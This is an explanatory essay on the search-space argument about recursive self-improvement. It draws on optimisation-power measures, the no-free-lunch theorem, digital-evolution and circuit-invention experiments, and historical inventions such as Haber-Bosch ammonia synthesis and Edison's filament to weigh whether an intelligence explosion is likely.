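# Optimisation pressure and the search-space argument in models of recursive self-improvement

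## What is the search-space argument?

In recursive self-improvement, a system helps to produce a better version of itself, which then helps to produce the next. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough to make the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) rise far faster than before. The search-space argument is an objection to assuming too readily that the first will lead to the second. Improving a design means finding a better one in a search space, the set of all candidate designs, and nearly all of these are useless. Self-improvement therefore depends on how well the system picks out the few that work.

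The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his reasoning is incomplete. An ultraintelligent machine would find improvements that humans miss, but the definition doesn't establish how many improvements there are to find, how many failed attempts each one takes, or whether the tenth takes more than the first.

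This question was hypothetical for decades, but it has become practical because AI systems now do much of the work of building AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the AI company Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development (R&D) work with people supervising it only in broad terms, and by August the figure was 26%. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said it wants a "true automated AI researcher" in less than two years, and that one start-up pursuing self-improving AI has raised $650 million. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity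 to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP assessed their letter and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but found that how much acceleration would result is much less well understood.

### Feedback, automation, acceleration and infinity

Writers on the subject often run together four conditions that can hold separately.

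Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say a feedback loop exists when a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. Most technologies have such loops. For example, engineers design new computer chips with software that runs on the previous ones. Feedback can also be weak. The website *intelligence explosion* describes self-improving programs that make small gains, use up a small stock of opportunities and then stop.

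Full automation of research is about who can do the work. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold at AI that can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. A laboratory could pass that threshold and still employ people. Its progress could also slow if the remaining problems got harder faster than the automated researchers got better. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but doubts that even fully autonomous self-improvement would become a runaway process.

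Self-sustaining acceleration is growth whose rate keeps rising while outside inputs, such as human labour and computing hardware, stay constant. A company that speeds up because it buys twice as many chips every year does not meet this condition, and on present evidence nobody does. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for acceleration to sustain itself, a one-unit gain on a standard index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9%, and there are signs that it is increasing. Naam thinks the feedback loop between AI capability and AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger than it is now. Both stress that the data are poor.

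Some equations produce growth to infinity in finite time, and Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for such growth. Chan and colleagues use the term for years of advances compressed into months or less, and they treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for achieving this through software alone. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The usual view is that the model stops matching reality before that point.

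Doubling times illustrate the differences. If some measure of AI capability doubles in 12 months, and every later doubling also takes 12 months, growth is steadily exponential. It may involve a lot of feedback, but it does not accelerate. If the doublings instead take 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3 (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), progress accelerates forever, but capability never becomes infinite on any particular date because the doubling times add up to an unlimited total. If each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 48 months. Ord points out that the commonly used growth equations, which raise capability to a fixed power, cannot produce the 12-6-4-3 pattern.

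### The parts of a search

Any search that makes progress has a generator that proposes candidates, a selection mechanism that decides which ones to try, keep and build on, and some memory of what worked.

Suppose an engineer wants a quieter desk fan. The generator is her sketching, in which she changes the number, angle or curve of the blades. For selection, she measures each new blade's noise and airflow on a stand and rejects any that is louder than the current best or moves less air. The memory is her drawings of the best blade so far, with notes on the failures, and she starts the next round of sketches from them. If she stopped measuring, her new blades would be as likely to get worse as better. Her hundredth blade would on average be no better than her first if she lost the drawings every evening.

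Some of the selection happens before any blade reaches the test stand. An engineer who knows a little acoustics never builds most of the blades she could draw, which saves her far more time than a faster stand would. This also blurs the line between generation and selection, because a generator that proposes only sensible blades has some selection built into it.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly the process favours better candidates over worse ones. Keeping only the quietest of a hundred blades applies much more pressure than keeping any blade that is quieter than average. Optimisation power describes the outcome by how unlikely random choice would be to produce a result that good, and theorists measure it in bits. A quiet blade that the engineer finds by this procedure is an engineered discovery. If one of her blades also halves the fan's electricity use, which she was not looking for,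 that is an accidental discovery.

### How fast the space grows

Suppose a workshop stocks 100 different components and a device uses any five of them. There are 75,287,520 possible sets of five, and testing one every minute without stopping would take about 143 years. With 200 components, there are 2,535,650,040 sets, and testing them at the same rate would take about 4,800 years. Doubling the number of components multiplies the number of sets by about 34. This is because each of the five places in the device has roughly twice as many candidates, and 2^5 is 32. The factor is slightly higher than 32 because no component can appear twice.

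The number of possible devices grows faster when each device uses more components. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten components from 100, and doubling the number of available components to 200 multiplies that by about 1,300. If the order of assembly also matters, each set of five components can make 120 different devices.

Better tools help less than one might expect. Suppose the workshop's new components also double the speed of its test bench. With 100 parts, a year of testing covered about 0.7% of the five-part sets. With 200 parts and the faster bench, a year covers about 0.04%, a seventeenth of the earlier share.

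### The premises

The argument can now stand as a short chain:

1. The number of possible combinations grows faster than the capacity to try them.
2. Useful combinations are rare among the possible ones.
3. A process that combines things blindly therefore stalls.
4. So a loop of self-improvement needs a selection mechanism that finds the useful combinations.

The loop may be an AI system that rewrites its own code, or it may be a firm, like the imaginary tool company in the economist Robin Hanson's opening contribution to his published debate with Yudkowsky.

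Premise 1 follows from arithmetic, provided that testing speed does not itself explode. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", illustrates premise 2 in his essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. He points out that if you jumble all the parts of a car at random, the result will almost never be anything that travels, not even a cart with wheels.

The step to premise 3 is weaker than it looks. Suppose that exactly one five-part set in every million is useful. The workshop with 100 components can then make about 75 useful devices, and the workshop with 200 can make about 2,500. A blind tester needs a million trials per find, on average, in either workshop, so the growth of the space has not slowed the finds. If each find also made the test bench faster, even blind combination would speed up.

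A stall needs a further assumption, that useful candidates become *rarer* as the search moves on to better designs. This is plausible because more advanced devices usually have more requirements that must be met together. If a blind choice meets each requirement one time in ten, a device with five requirements turns up once in 100,000 trials and a device with ten turns up once in ten billion. Each extra requirement multiplies the number of trials needed by ten, so a tool that only doubles the speed of testing can't keep up. This calculation assumes that all the requirements must be met at once, and a search that can keep partial successes avoids most of the increase. The argument therefore depends mainly on the premise about rarity, especially on how rarity changes during the search, and less on the huge totals in premise 1.

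### The weak reading and the strong reading

Premise 4 has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, a self-improving loop needs some selection. On the strong reading, that selection must itself improve, fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

Hardly anyone disputes the weak reading, and people who take an intelligence explosion seriously already build it into their scenarios. The blog post *toy ai takeoff model* describes an algorithm that searches part of the space for a better algorithm, switches to it if it finds one, and otherwise does nothing. The switching rule is a selection mechanism, and the model simply assumes that the algorithm can recognise a better version. Chan and colleagues likewise expect AI agents to test changes quickly, observe the results and identify the changes that speed up their own progress. Good's scenario is also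 consistent with the weak reading, since an ultraintelligent designer would not combine parts at random.

The weak reading does count against any scenario in which more components, more copies of a program or more generated code are enough by themselves to produce a runaway. It also puts a condition on full automation. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, takes up the idea that an improvement loop always relies on some signal to stand in for human judgment. Programming and mathematics supply such a signal, because a machine can check many of the answers. Where no such signal exists, a person has to keep doing the selecting, so the loop is not closed. Chan and colleagues grant part of this point, writing that advances in fields such as biology might have to rely on real-world feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

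An early version of the strong reading appears in Alexander Kruel's 2011 essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. Kruel compares intelligence to a searchlight that picks out discoveries nobody knew were there. An explosion would require each increase in intelligence to extend the beam by much more than the distance to the next discovery grows. Suppose the first improvement takes one month to find and each later one needs twice as many trials as the one before. A searcher who never gets better will take one month, then two, four and eight. A searcher who doubles in efficiency with every find keeps making one improvement a month. To accelerate, the searcher has to more than double its efficiency each time.

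If the strong reading is right and the requirement is not met, neither self-sustaining acceleration nor growth to infinity will happen. Feedback and full automation could still occur, because a laboratory with no humans could still be the searcher who takes one month, then two, then four. AI would then make a great deal of AI progress, but the pace would flatten out unless somebody kept adding hardware.

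However, the strong reading is too demanding as a claim about selection alone. The doubling in efficiency could come from trials that use less computing power, or from a generator that proposes fewer hopeless candidates, even if the final test stayed the same. Several obstacles that Chan and colleagues discuss affect the search as a whole: diminishing returns make finds rarer, shortages of computing power limit the number of experiments, and months-long training runs set a minimum time for some trials. A more defensible version is that the whole search must improve faster than finds become rarer. Selection still matters most when hardware is constant, because the number of trials can then grow only if better software reduces the computing power each one needs.

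Whether searches improve that fast is an empirical question, and Kruel offers no measurement, saying only that he does not find the assumption reasonable. In his dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky warns against settling the question by looking at past rates. A sceptic in the dialogue, speaking when hominids have only just begun to talk, insists that brains cannot change the world quickly, because everyone knows that evolution takes millions of years to climb through the search space. The sceptic describes evolution correctly but is wrong about brains, which search in a different way. The example counts against treating the speed of earlier searches as a ceiling, but it gives no reason to think that AI research is about to undergo the same kind of change. In the longer *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recast Good's claim as a question about the growth from reinvesting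 intelligence in itself, and called it an open problem.

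## How can a search succeed in a space too large to try out?

A search can succeed in a huge space if testing one candidate reveals something about others and the searcher keeps what already works. The size of the space then matters much less than its layout, meaning which designs are close to each other and how many of the designs between them are useful. This weakens the argument that self-improvement will stall because better designs are rare, since an extremely rare design can still be easy to reach. The difficulty is then finding a source of feedback to guide the search.

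### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky treats invention, planning and biological evolution as cases of one process, optimisation, which hits small targets in a large space. In *Optimization* he extends his example of the jumbled car to a Toyota Corolla. Even shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner gives thousands of configurations, nearly all of which are cars without working air conditioning. The Corolla's designers did not find the best possible car, since a few arrangements of its atoms would make a faster or safer one, but they still had to hit a minute target.

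Yudkowsky turns this into a measure. Rank all the possible outcomes by preference, count those at least as good as the one the process reached, and divide by the total. The result is the chance that a random pick would do as well. Optimisation power is minus the base-2 logarithm of that chance:

optimisation power = −log2 (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a process that reaches the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so a random pick would do as well a quarter of the time, and the optimisation power is 2 bits. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good, so a one-in-a-million result corresponds to about 20 bits (2^20 is 1,048,576).

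The scale also shows how slowly blind trials add bits. The best of a million random candidates lies, on average, in about the top millionth, so a million trials yield about 20 bits. Doubling the number of trials adds only about one bit, so reaching 60 bits this way would take about a billion billion attempts.

The measure depends on two things the user has to supply. The first is the baseline distribution, which defines a "random pick". It might cover all arrangements of the atoms, all arrangements of the car parts, or all the designs a trained engineer might sketch, and the Corolla scores far more bits against the first than against the last. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky observes that people tend to leave out "obvious" solutions because their own minds find them without noticeable effort, so they see no achievement when a machine finds one. A commenter on *Towards Measures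 of Optimisation* thinks that choosing the baseline is "the entire problem". A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, for example, but measuring how much easier requires already knowing what makes one task harder than another.

The second is the preference ordering, which records which outcomes are better but not by how much. The second best of three outcomes always scores about 0.6 bits, whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries numerical values instead of ranks, but then adding one terrible outcome to the list, even one that could never happen, can make the score arbitrarily low.

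The search-space argument's most serious omission is the trials, time and other resources a search uses. As one reader of *Optimization* pointed out, if nobody counts these, the best algorithm is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky addresses this by dividing optimisation power by the resources used, and he defines intelligence as efficient optimisation. By that standard he calls evolution stupid, because engineers use vastly less time and material, even though they cannot yet build a butterfly. He does not say how to combine years, energy and trials into one figure.

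This gap matters in debates about an intelligence explosion. The post *What is optimization power, formally?* criticises Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for relying on the term without properly defining it, and for ignoring computational complexity, the theory of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The second criticism is more serious, because a score in bits describes how good a result is but can't be used to work out how long the next result will take.

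### Forty switches

Two searches can reach the same result after very different numbers of tries. Imagine a machine with 40 on-off switches that runs at exactly one setting. There are 2^40 settings, about 1.1 trillion, so finding the right one takes 40 bits of optimisation power whatever method the operator uses. If the only signal is whether the machine runs, an operator who tries settings at random will need about 1.1 trillion tries on average. At one try a second, that is about 35,000 years. Working through the settings in order avoids repeats and halves the average.

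If each switch also has a lamp that lights when the switch is in the right position, the operator needs at most 40 tests and finishes in under a minute.

The gain comes from structure and feedback together. The structure is that the right position of each switch doesn't depend on the others. The feedback is the lamp, without which the operator could not make use of that independence. Most real problems fall somewhere between the two machines. Suppose that several switches share a lamp, which lights only when all of them are right:

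| Switches per lamp | Number of lamps | Most tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 8 | 248 |
| 10 | 4 | 4,092 |
| 20 | 2 | about 2.1 million |
| 40 | 1 | about 1.1 trillion |

The target and the space are the same in every row. The number of tries needed depends almost entirely on how many switches have to be right at once before the operator learns anything.

In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader called Toby compared two tasks. The first is to write ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours are the same, and the second is to write ten million that play as a pleasant song. Only two strings solve the first task, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings solve the second, so a solution scores fewer bits, yet the second task is plainly harder, since a few lines of code solve the first. Yudkowsky replied that the first task is easy only for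 someone who can see the pattern. A searcher who could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed would find it harder than the song. He answers the objection to the measure, but he also concedes that, in practice, the number of bits does not measure how hard a problem is for a searcher who can use its structure.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) analyses a version of an example that the biologist Richard Dawkins made famous. A lock has 23 wheels, each showing a letter from A to Z, and opens on one phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels at random once a second will need about 10^25 years to open it, but someone who leaves each wheel alone once it shows the right letter will need about ten minutes at most.

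The ten minutes is for the worst case, in which the letters have to come right in one fixed order. Arthur compares this to the puzzle of turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time, where every step must be a real word: HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL. If the letters can come right in any order, the lock takes about 97 spins. For a phrase of L letters from an alphabet of b letters, the average number of spins is:

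- b^L for random search
- bL − (L − 1) for cumulative search in a fixed order
- about b × (ln L + 0.58) for cumulative search in any order

Doubling the length of the phrase squares the first figure, roughly doubles the second and adds only about 18 spins to the third. Adding more searchers does little to make up for a lack of such feedback. A billion people spinning a billion locks at random would still need about 10^16 years.

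Cumulative search also needs a reliable memory. Suppose 20 of the 23 wheels are right, but each of these has a one-in-ten chance of being spun again by mistake. The searcher will lose about two correct letters per round and gain about one every nine rounds. Rudy Arthur calculates an error threshold, a rate of such losses above which the search becomes effectively random.

However, a search can be far better than blind trial without speeding up. On average, the first match takes fewer than two spins, when all 23 letters are still wrong, and the last takes 26. The method is equally good throughout, but fewer improvements are left to find as the search goes on.

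*On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) summarises how the mathematician Gregory Chaitin compared search strategies by modelling evolution as random changes to computer programs. Trying everything takes on the order of 2^N mutations to reach a target of size N. Making the changes in the ideal order takes about N, but this requires knowing the structure of the answer beforehand. Random changes that build on earlier successes take between N^2 and N^3. If N is 40 and we ignore constant factors, the three figures are about 1.1 trillion, 40, and between 1,600 and 64,000. Retaining successes therefore provides most of the gain, but it still takes 40 to 1,600 times as many mutations as the ideal order, so a better searcher could improve on it considerably.

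### The no-free-lunch theorem

A real problem may not offer clues to guide the search. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that no search method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem.

In their set-up, there is a finite set of candidates, and each candidate has a score from a finite set of scores. A problem is any assignment of scores to candidates. A search algorithm is a rule that takes the candidates tested so far, with their scores, and picks an untested one. For any two algorithms a1 and a2, any number of tests m and any sequence of scores d:

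Σ P(d | f, m, a1) = Σ P(d | f, m, a2)

Here P is the probability of getting that sequence, and the sum runs over every possible problem f. An algorithm that beats random search on some problems must therefore do worse than it on the rest. A climber who always heads uphill is no better on average at finding a peak than one who always heads downhill.

Suppose, for example, that there are three candidates, each either good or bad, which makes eight possible problems. You test the first candidate and find that it is good. Four problems fit this result, and the second and third candidates are each good in two of them, so you have learned nothing about which to test next. Whatever rule you use to choose candidates, you will find a good one within two tests in six of the eight problems.

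The proof gives every problem equal weight, which is a very strange assumption about the world. Nearly all the problems in the average are pure noise, in which similar candidates have unrelated scores. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data, makes this precise. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten binary digits, because there are too few short programs. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that real-world datasets, by contrast, are highly compressible, and that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns too. Even GPT language models with random settings, before any training, have this bias.

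An algorithm can be bad on average over all conceivable problems and still be good on nearly every problem that anyone will meet. So the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out a general-purpose algorithm, although *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often use a version of it for machine learning to argue that it does. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the theorem's equal-weight assumption absurd for real situations, and points out that learning from examples provably works if we prefer simple theories and assume some general bias towards structured environments. A general searcher can therefore exist in a structured world, and human engineers are fairly good evidence that one does.

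The theorem does require a successful algorithm to reflect the particular structure of the problems it faces. Wolpert and Macready show that performance depends on how well the algorithm is "aligned" with those problems, and they insist that it is not enough for structure to exist. They support this with a second kind of average, taken over all the ways in which some problems could be more likely than others, and the algorithms again perform equally well.

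A self-improving program therefore needs assumptions that fit its problems. It can get them from its designers or learn them from data, though learning works only if new cases resemble old ones. Judging a new search method by its record depends on the same condition. Wolpert and Macready find no justification, without further assumptions, for using an algorithm's past behaviour on a problem to predict its future behaviour on that problem. A program that adopts a new search routine because it did better on past tasks is assuming that future tasks will be similar. This is usually reasonable, but the assumption may fail if the program changes the kind of problem it works on.

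The theorem has little bearing on speed. Wolpert and Macready count the distinct candidates an algorithm tests, not clock time or the computing power each test takes. A program that needed a tenth of the computing power for each test would finish ten times sooner, but it would do no better by their count.

### Taking the stepping stones away

A stepping stone is an intermediate design that is useful enough to keep and makes a more complex one easier to reach. Stepping stones help a search succeed because they reward the searcher for being partly right. Two computer experiments removed them to test how much they matter.

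*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 copies of one ancestor, a program of 50 instructions. It needed 15 of them to copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. Mutations could swap in any of 26 instructions, only one of which, *nand*, performs a logic operation.

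Organisms earned extra processing time if they combined instructions to compute any of nine logic functions. The simplest doubled an organism's supply. The hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. It takes at least five *nand* operations, and the shortest program for it that the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions. They then varied which functions earned a reward:

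| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and the simpler functions, minus one or two | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tested more distinct programs than the first group, 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million, so a shortage of trials does not explain the last row. There are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of the ancestor's length. The first group's average is about two parts in 10^64 of that number, yet nearly half of its runs found EQU.

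The middle row shows that no particular stepping stone was essential. The researchers tried all 36 ways of removing one or two simpler rewards, with ten populations for each, and EQU evolved in at least one of the ten every time. The success rate fell from 46% to 34%, which could be chance. The lines of descent also took between 51 and 721 steps to reach EQU, although 16 well-chosen mutations to the ancestor would have been enough.

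In one lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, a single mutation completed EQU, but the function depended on 35 of the organism's 60 instructions, 22 of which also served simpler functions. The mutation just before it had cut the organism's fitness by more than half, yet EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed that earlier mutation. The same thing happened in two other populations. A selection rule that rejected every setback would have blocked these routes to EQU, so stronger optimisation pressure isn't always better.

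An obvious objection is that the researchers rigged the experiment by rewarding functions that build on one another. They answer that evolutionary theory requires this, and that EQU never evolved without it. This is a good defence of the experiment as biology, but it does not show how often other problems have intermediate steps that lead towards a solution.

*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) found much the same in a model of invention. (This is the economist W. Brian Arthur, not the Arthur of the combination lock.) The program began with one elementary component, the NAND gate, and a list of useful functions such as comparing or adding binary numbers. At each step it wired together two to 12 existing circuits at random. It kept the new circuit if it came closer to one of the listed functions than any earlier circuit had, or if it did the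 same job with fewer components. Later circuits could then use it as a component.

The most impressive product was an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. A circuit with the same number of inputs and outputs could compute any of more than 10^177,554 functions, only one of which is addition. The program found the adder within 64,000 steps. Each step could involve many trial combinations, but no feasible number of blind trials would cover more than a tiny fraction of that space.

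For this run, Arthur and Polak had cut the list to functions they considered useful for building adders. One of these was the full adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits and a carried digit. When they removed it, the program did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. With the full adder on the list, the program sometimes found the 2-bit adder before the full adder, because partial progress towards one goal also helped with the other.

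The choice of goals affected speed as well as success. A longer and more varied list produced a wider range of circuits, but some runs with it took over 675,000 steps to produce a 4-bit adder, more than ten times as many as the short list required for the harder 8-bit one. Better selection made the search much faster, which gives some support to the strong reading of the search-space argument, although the improvement came from two people who already knew how adders work.

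Other results count against the strong reading. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, W. Brian Arthur describes long quiet periods followed by bursts. For example, a full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, and 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders would follow fairly quickly. The rule for selecting circuits did not change during a burst, but the program had a better part to build with, so its random combinations were more likely to be useful. Harder designs can therefore become reachable without a change in the selection mechanism. A model with a fixed list of goals is not a good test of whether the bursts could keep coming faster, and some of the complex goals were never met.

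Arthur and Polak also replaced the complex functions on the list with goals that had no pattern, which were random tables of inputs and outputs. The program often failed to reach them. Random tables also worked less well than the ordinary functions as intermediate goals. These results are close to what one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem. Yudkowsky similarly argues in *Measuring Optimization Power* that optimisation needs structure in the goals as well as in the world, because completely disordered preferences would make it as futile as a completely disordered universe would.

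### Starting close, again and again

Sometimes a search must go a long way without intermediate improvements to guide it. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) asked how long evolution needs to find a gene with a new function in that case. They modelled a gene as a string written in a four-letter alphabet, like DNA. The target was a particular sequence and every sequence within a certain distance of it. Outside that region, natural selection favoured no sequence over another.

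They found a sharp threshold for how wide the target region must be. A random sequence matches the target in about a quarter of its positions by chance. If the region is wide enough to include sequences that match no better than this, evolution finds it in polynomial time, which grows as a fixed power of the gene's length. If the region is any narrower, the time grows exponentially with length. Bacterial genes have about 1,000 letters on average, and at that length exponential time can far exceed the age of life on Earth.

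A search that starts near its target still needs selection. Suppose a gene of 1,000 letters has only ten wrong. A random mutation has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting a wrong letter, and then a 1 in 3 chance of correcting it. So only one mutation in 300 brings the sequence closer to the target, while 297 take it further away, and without selection to remove the harmful changes the sequence drifts off.

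Several apparent remedies also fail. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that running many independent searches in parallel does not help enough if they start far from the target, unless their number also grows exponentially. Recombination, the mixing of genes between organisms, shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to the gene's length. Scattering many targets at random through the space may not help enough either. The result about parallel searches matters for the idea that a great many copies of an AI system would be enough for a runaway. If the copies search blindly and start far from anything useful, the hardware will run out before there are enough of them to find it.

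A search can succeed by starting close to the target and repeatedly restarting from the same place. Chatterjee and colleagues call this a regeneration process. For example, an organism can accidentally duplicate a gene, leaving a spare copy that is free to mutate while the original keeps working. Most of these copies mutate away from the target and never become useful, but new ones keep appearing.

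As a rough calculation, suppose each copy of a gene starts three mutations from the target and gets only three mutations before a fresh copy replaces it. For a gene of 1,000 letters, the chance that all three are right is about one in 4.5 billion. For 2,000 letters it is one in 36 billion. Doubling the length therefore makes the search eight times longer, whereas in an exponential search it would at least square the time. Billions of attempts are feasible for bacteria, though they would be a lot for an engineer. The search can succeed without any selection along the way, provided there is a way to recognise the target when a copy reaches it.

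This result differs from that of the combination lock, where cumulative search always wins easily, because the lock gives feedback at any distance from the target. Every correct letter counts from the first spin, whereas a gene in the model of Chatterjee and colleagues gets no credit until it is inside the target region. Real searches have useful feedback in some regions and none in others, which is why an inventor who modifies a working device usually has better prospects than one who starts with a pile of parts.

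All this assumes that useful sequences are rare, and sometimes they are not. Chatterjee and colleagues mention that biochemists found a new ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction, in a pool of random sequences. They doubt that this could be a general solution for long genes, but they think biologists should measure how functions are distributed through sequence space. They also propose testing their own theory in the laboratory by damaging a known gene with a few mutations, releasing many copies, and counting how many attempts it takes for one to mutate back.

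## How much of invention has been luck?

In the combination lock, the digital organisms and the circuit program, chance supplied the candidates and a fixed rule kept the good ones. Human inventors can often predict what will work before they try it. But if their most important discoveries have still come from luck, greater intelligence may not speed up invention much, including the invention of better AI.

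### Kruel's argument and the replies

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel accepts that intelligence has advantages over evolution. An intelligent agent can pursue goals, think ahead, run experiments and copy solutions that others have found. It can also cross a "fitness gap", a stretch of designs that are all worse than the present one, where evolution would get stuck. But he thinks intelligence and evolution both rely on "dumb luck" for anything really new. The discoveries that matter most are unknown unknowns, which no searcher can aim at because nobody knows they are missing. He thinks a dramatic improvement in intelligence would need discoveries of this kind.

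Kruel's searchlight condition is a separate claim about speed. It holds that the reach of the search must grow faster than the distance between discoveries. He doubts that this happens, because each gain in intelligence seems to require more time and computing power than the last.

The role of luck in invention doesn't by itself rule out an intelligence explosion. A searcher who tests blindly still finds things faster when trials become quicker. Luck would prevent an explosion only if finds also became rarer faster than trials became quicker, and that would equally stop a search that involved no luck.

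Some of the replies under Kruel's post make a similar point. One reader wrote that evolution produced intelligence by trial and error, so engineers could improve it the same way, only faster. Another objected that innovation can't be random noise, because there is more of it where scientists are more numerous, more able and in closer contact. But more scientists would make more discoveries even if every discovery were luck, so only the point about ability counts against Kruel, and the reader gave no figures for it.

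Kruel's main example is flight. A harpy eagle can lift more than three-quarters of its own weight, and a large cargo aircraft can take off with a load almost equal to its empty weight. He concludes that engineers have never built anything that flies much better than animals do. Several readers answered that small flyers have a physical advantage. If you double every dimension of an animal, it becomes eight times as heavy, but its muscles and bones become only about four times as strong. Another reader pointed out that cars, trains and boats travel faster than any animal can, and for longer. Kruel also asked why no program had ever taught itself chess from the rules alone. A later reply notes that one has since done so by playing against itself.

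The most useful contribution came from a commenter, antigonus, in the discussion under *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog, 2011). Let f(x, y) be the difficulty, for a designer of intelligence x, of building a designer of intelligence y. An explosion requires f(x, x + 1) to fall fairly quickly as x rises. People often argue that smarter designers are better at designing intelligence, but this means only that f(x, y) falls as x rises for a fixed y.

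Suppose a designer at level 100 needs 12 months to build one at level 101 and would need 40 months to build one at level 102. The level 101 designer can build one at level 102 in 20 months. It is twice as fast as its maker at the same task, but the second step still takes 8 months longer than the first. This example illustrates Kruel's condition without the searchlight metaphor or any assumption about luck.

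### Four inventions

Kruel asks how much of our knowledge came from luck and how much from deliberate problem-solving, but he does not work through any cases.

In 1908 the chemist Fritz Haber offered the German company BASF a way to make ammonia, the basis of artificial fertiliser, from hydrogen and nitrogen under high pressure. The process needed a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. Haber had found that osmium and uranium worked well, but neither suited a factory. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, Bosch (1932) recalled that the world's entire supply of osmium was a few kilograms, and that uranium could not tolerate oxygen or water.

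BASF's chemists built 24 small test reactors and ran them day and night for years, completing 20,000 tests. Lernhelfer's *Alwin Mittasch*, a German school encyclopedia's entry on the chemist who directed the search, puts the number of different catalysts at over 3,000, so each was tested six or seven times on average. 80 chemical elements can form 82,160 different sets of three, before anyone varies the proportions or the method of preparation.

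Mittasch had reasons for the mixtures he tested, but which of them turned out to be good was a matter of luck. According to the reference entry *Mittasch, Alwin*, he assumed that the metal briefly combines with nitrogen during the reaction. He remembered from an abandoned project that such compounds form best in the presence of certain stable oxides, so he turned to mixtures. The best was iron with oxides of aluminium and potassium. The team did not need a full explanation, because they were selecting for speed, durability and price and could measure whether they had succeeded. Bosch said that his team had a broadly correct idea from the start but could explain the mixtures properly only many years later. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) describes researchers still working out what the added substances do.

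The same project also had a real accident when the first two large reactor tubes burst after 80 hours. The literature pointed to nitrogen as the cause, but Bosch found no trace of it in the damaged steel. Under a microscope he saw that hydrogen had stripped the carbon out of the metal. Chemical engineers rarely examined metal this way at the time, and Bosch knew how only because he had started out as a metallurgist. After several remedies failed, he reasoned that one part of the wall could hold the pressure while another kept the gas in. He put a thin lining of soft steel inside a strong jacket and drilled holes in the jacket, so that any hydrogen seeping through the lining could escape harmlessly. The first reactor built this way worked. The failure and Bosch's background were both matters of luck, but he found the solution by diagnosing the problem, which makes it a good example of the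 gap-jumping that Kruel grants to intelligence.

Thomas Edison's search for a lamp filament, the thread that glows inside the bulb, is a famous example of trial and error. Late in life he said he had tested at least 6,000 plant materials, though this was his own recollection and he had a reputation for hard work to maintain. Theory also guided the search. Edison had worked out that the filament needed a high electrical resistance, because otherwise the copper wiring for a city would cost too much. His team carbonised many materials and timed how long each one glowed. A cotton thread lasted more than half a day in 1879, and bamboo later lasted over 1,000 hours. Which plant would do best was a matter of luck, but the team could easily compare them by seeing which lamps stayed lit.

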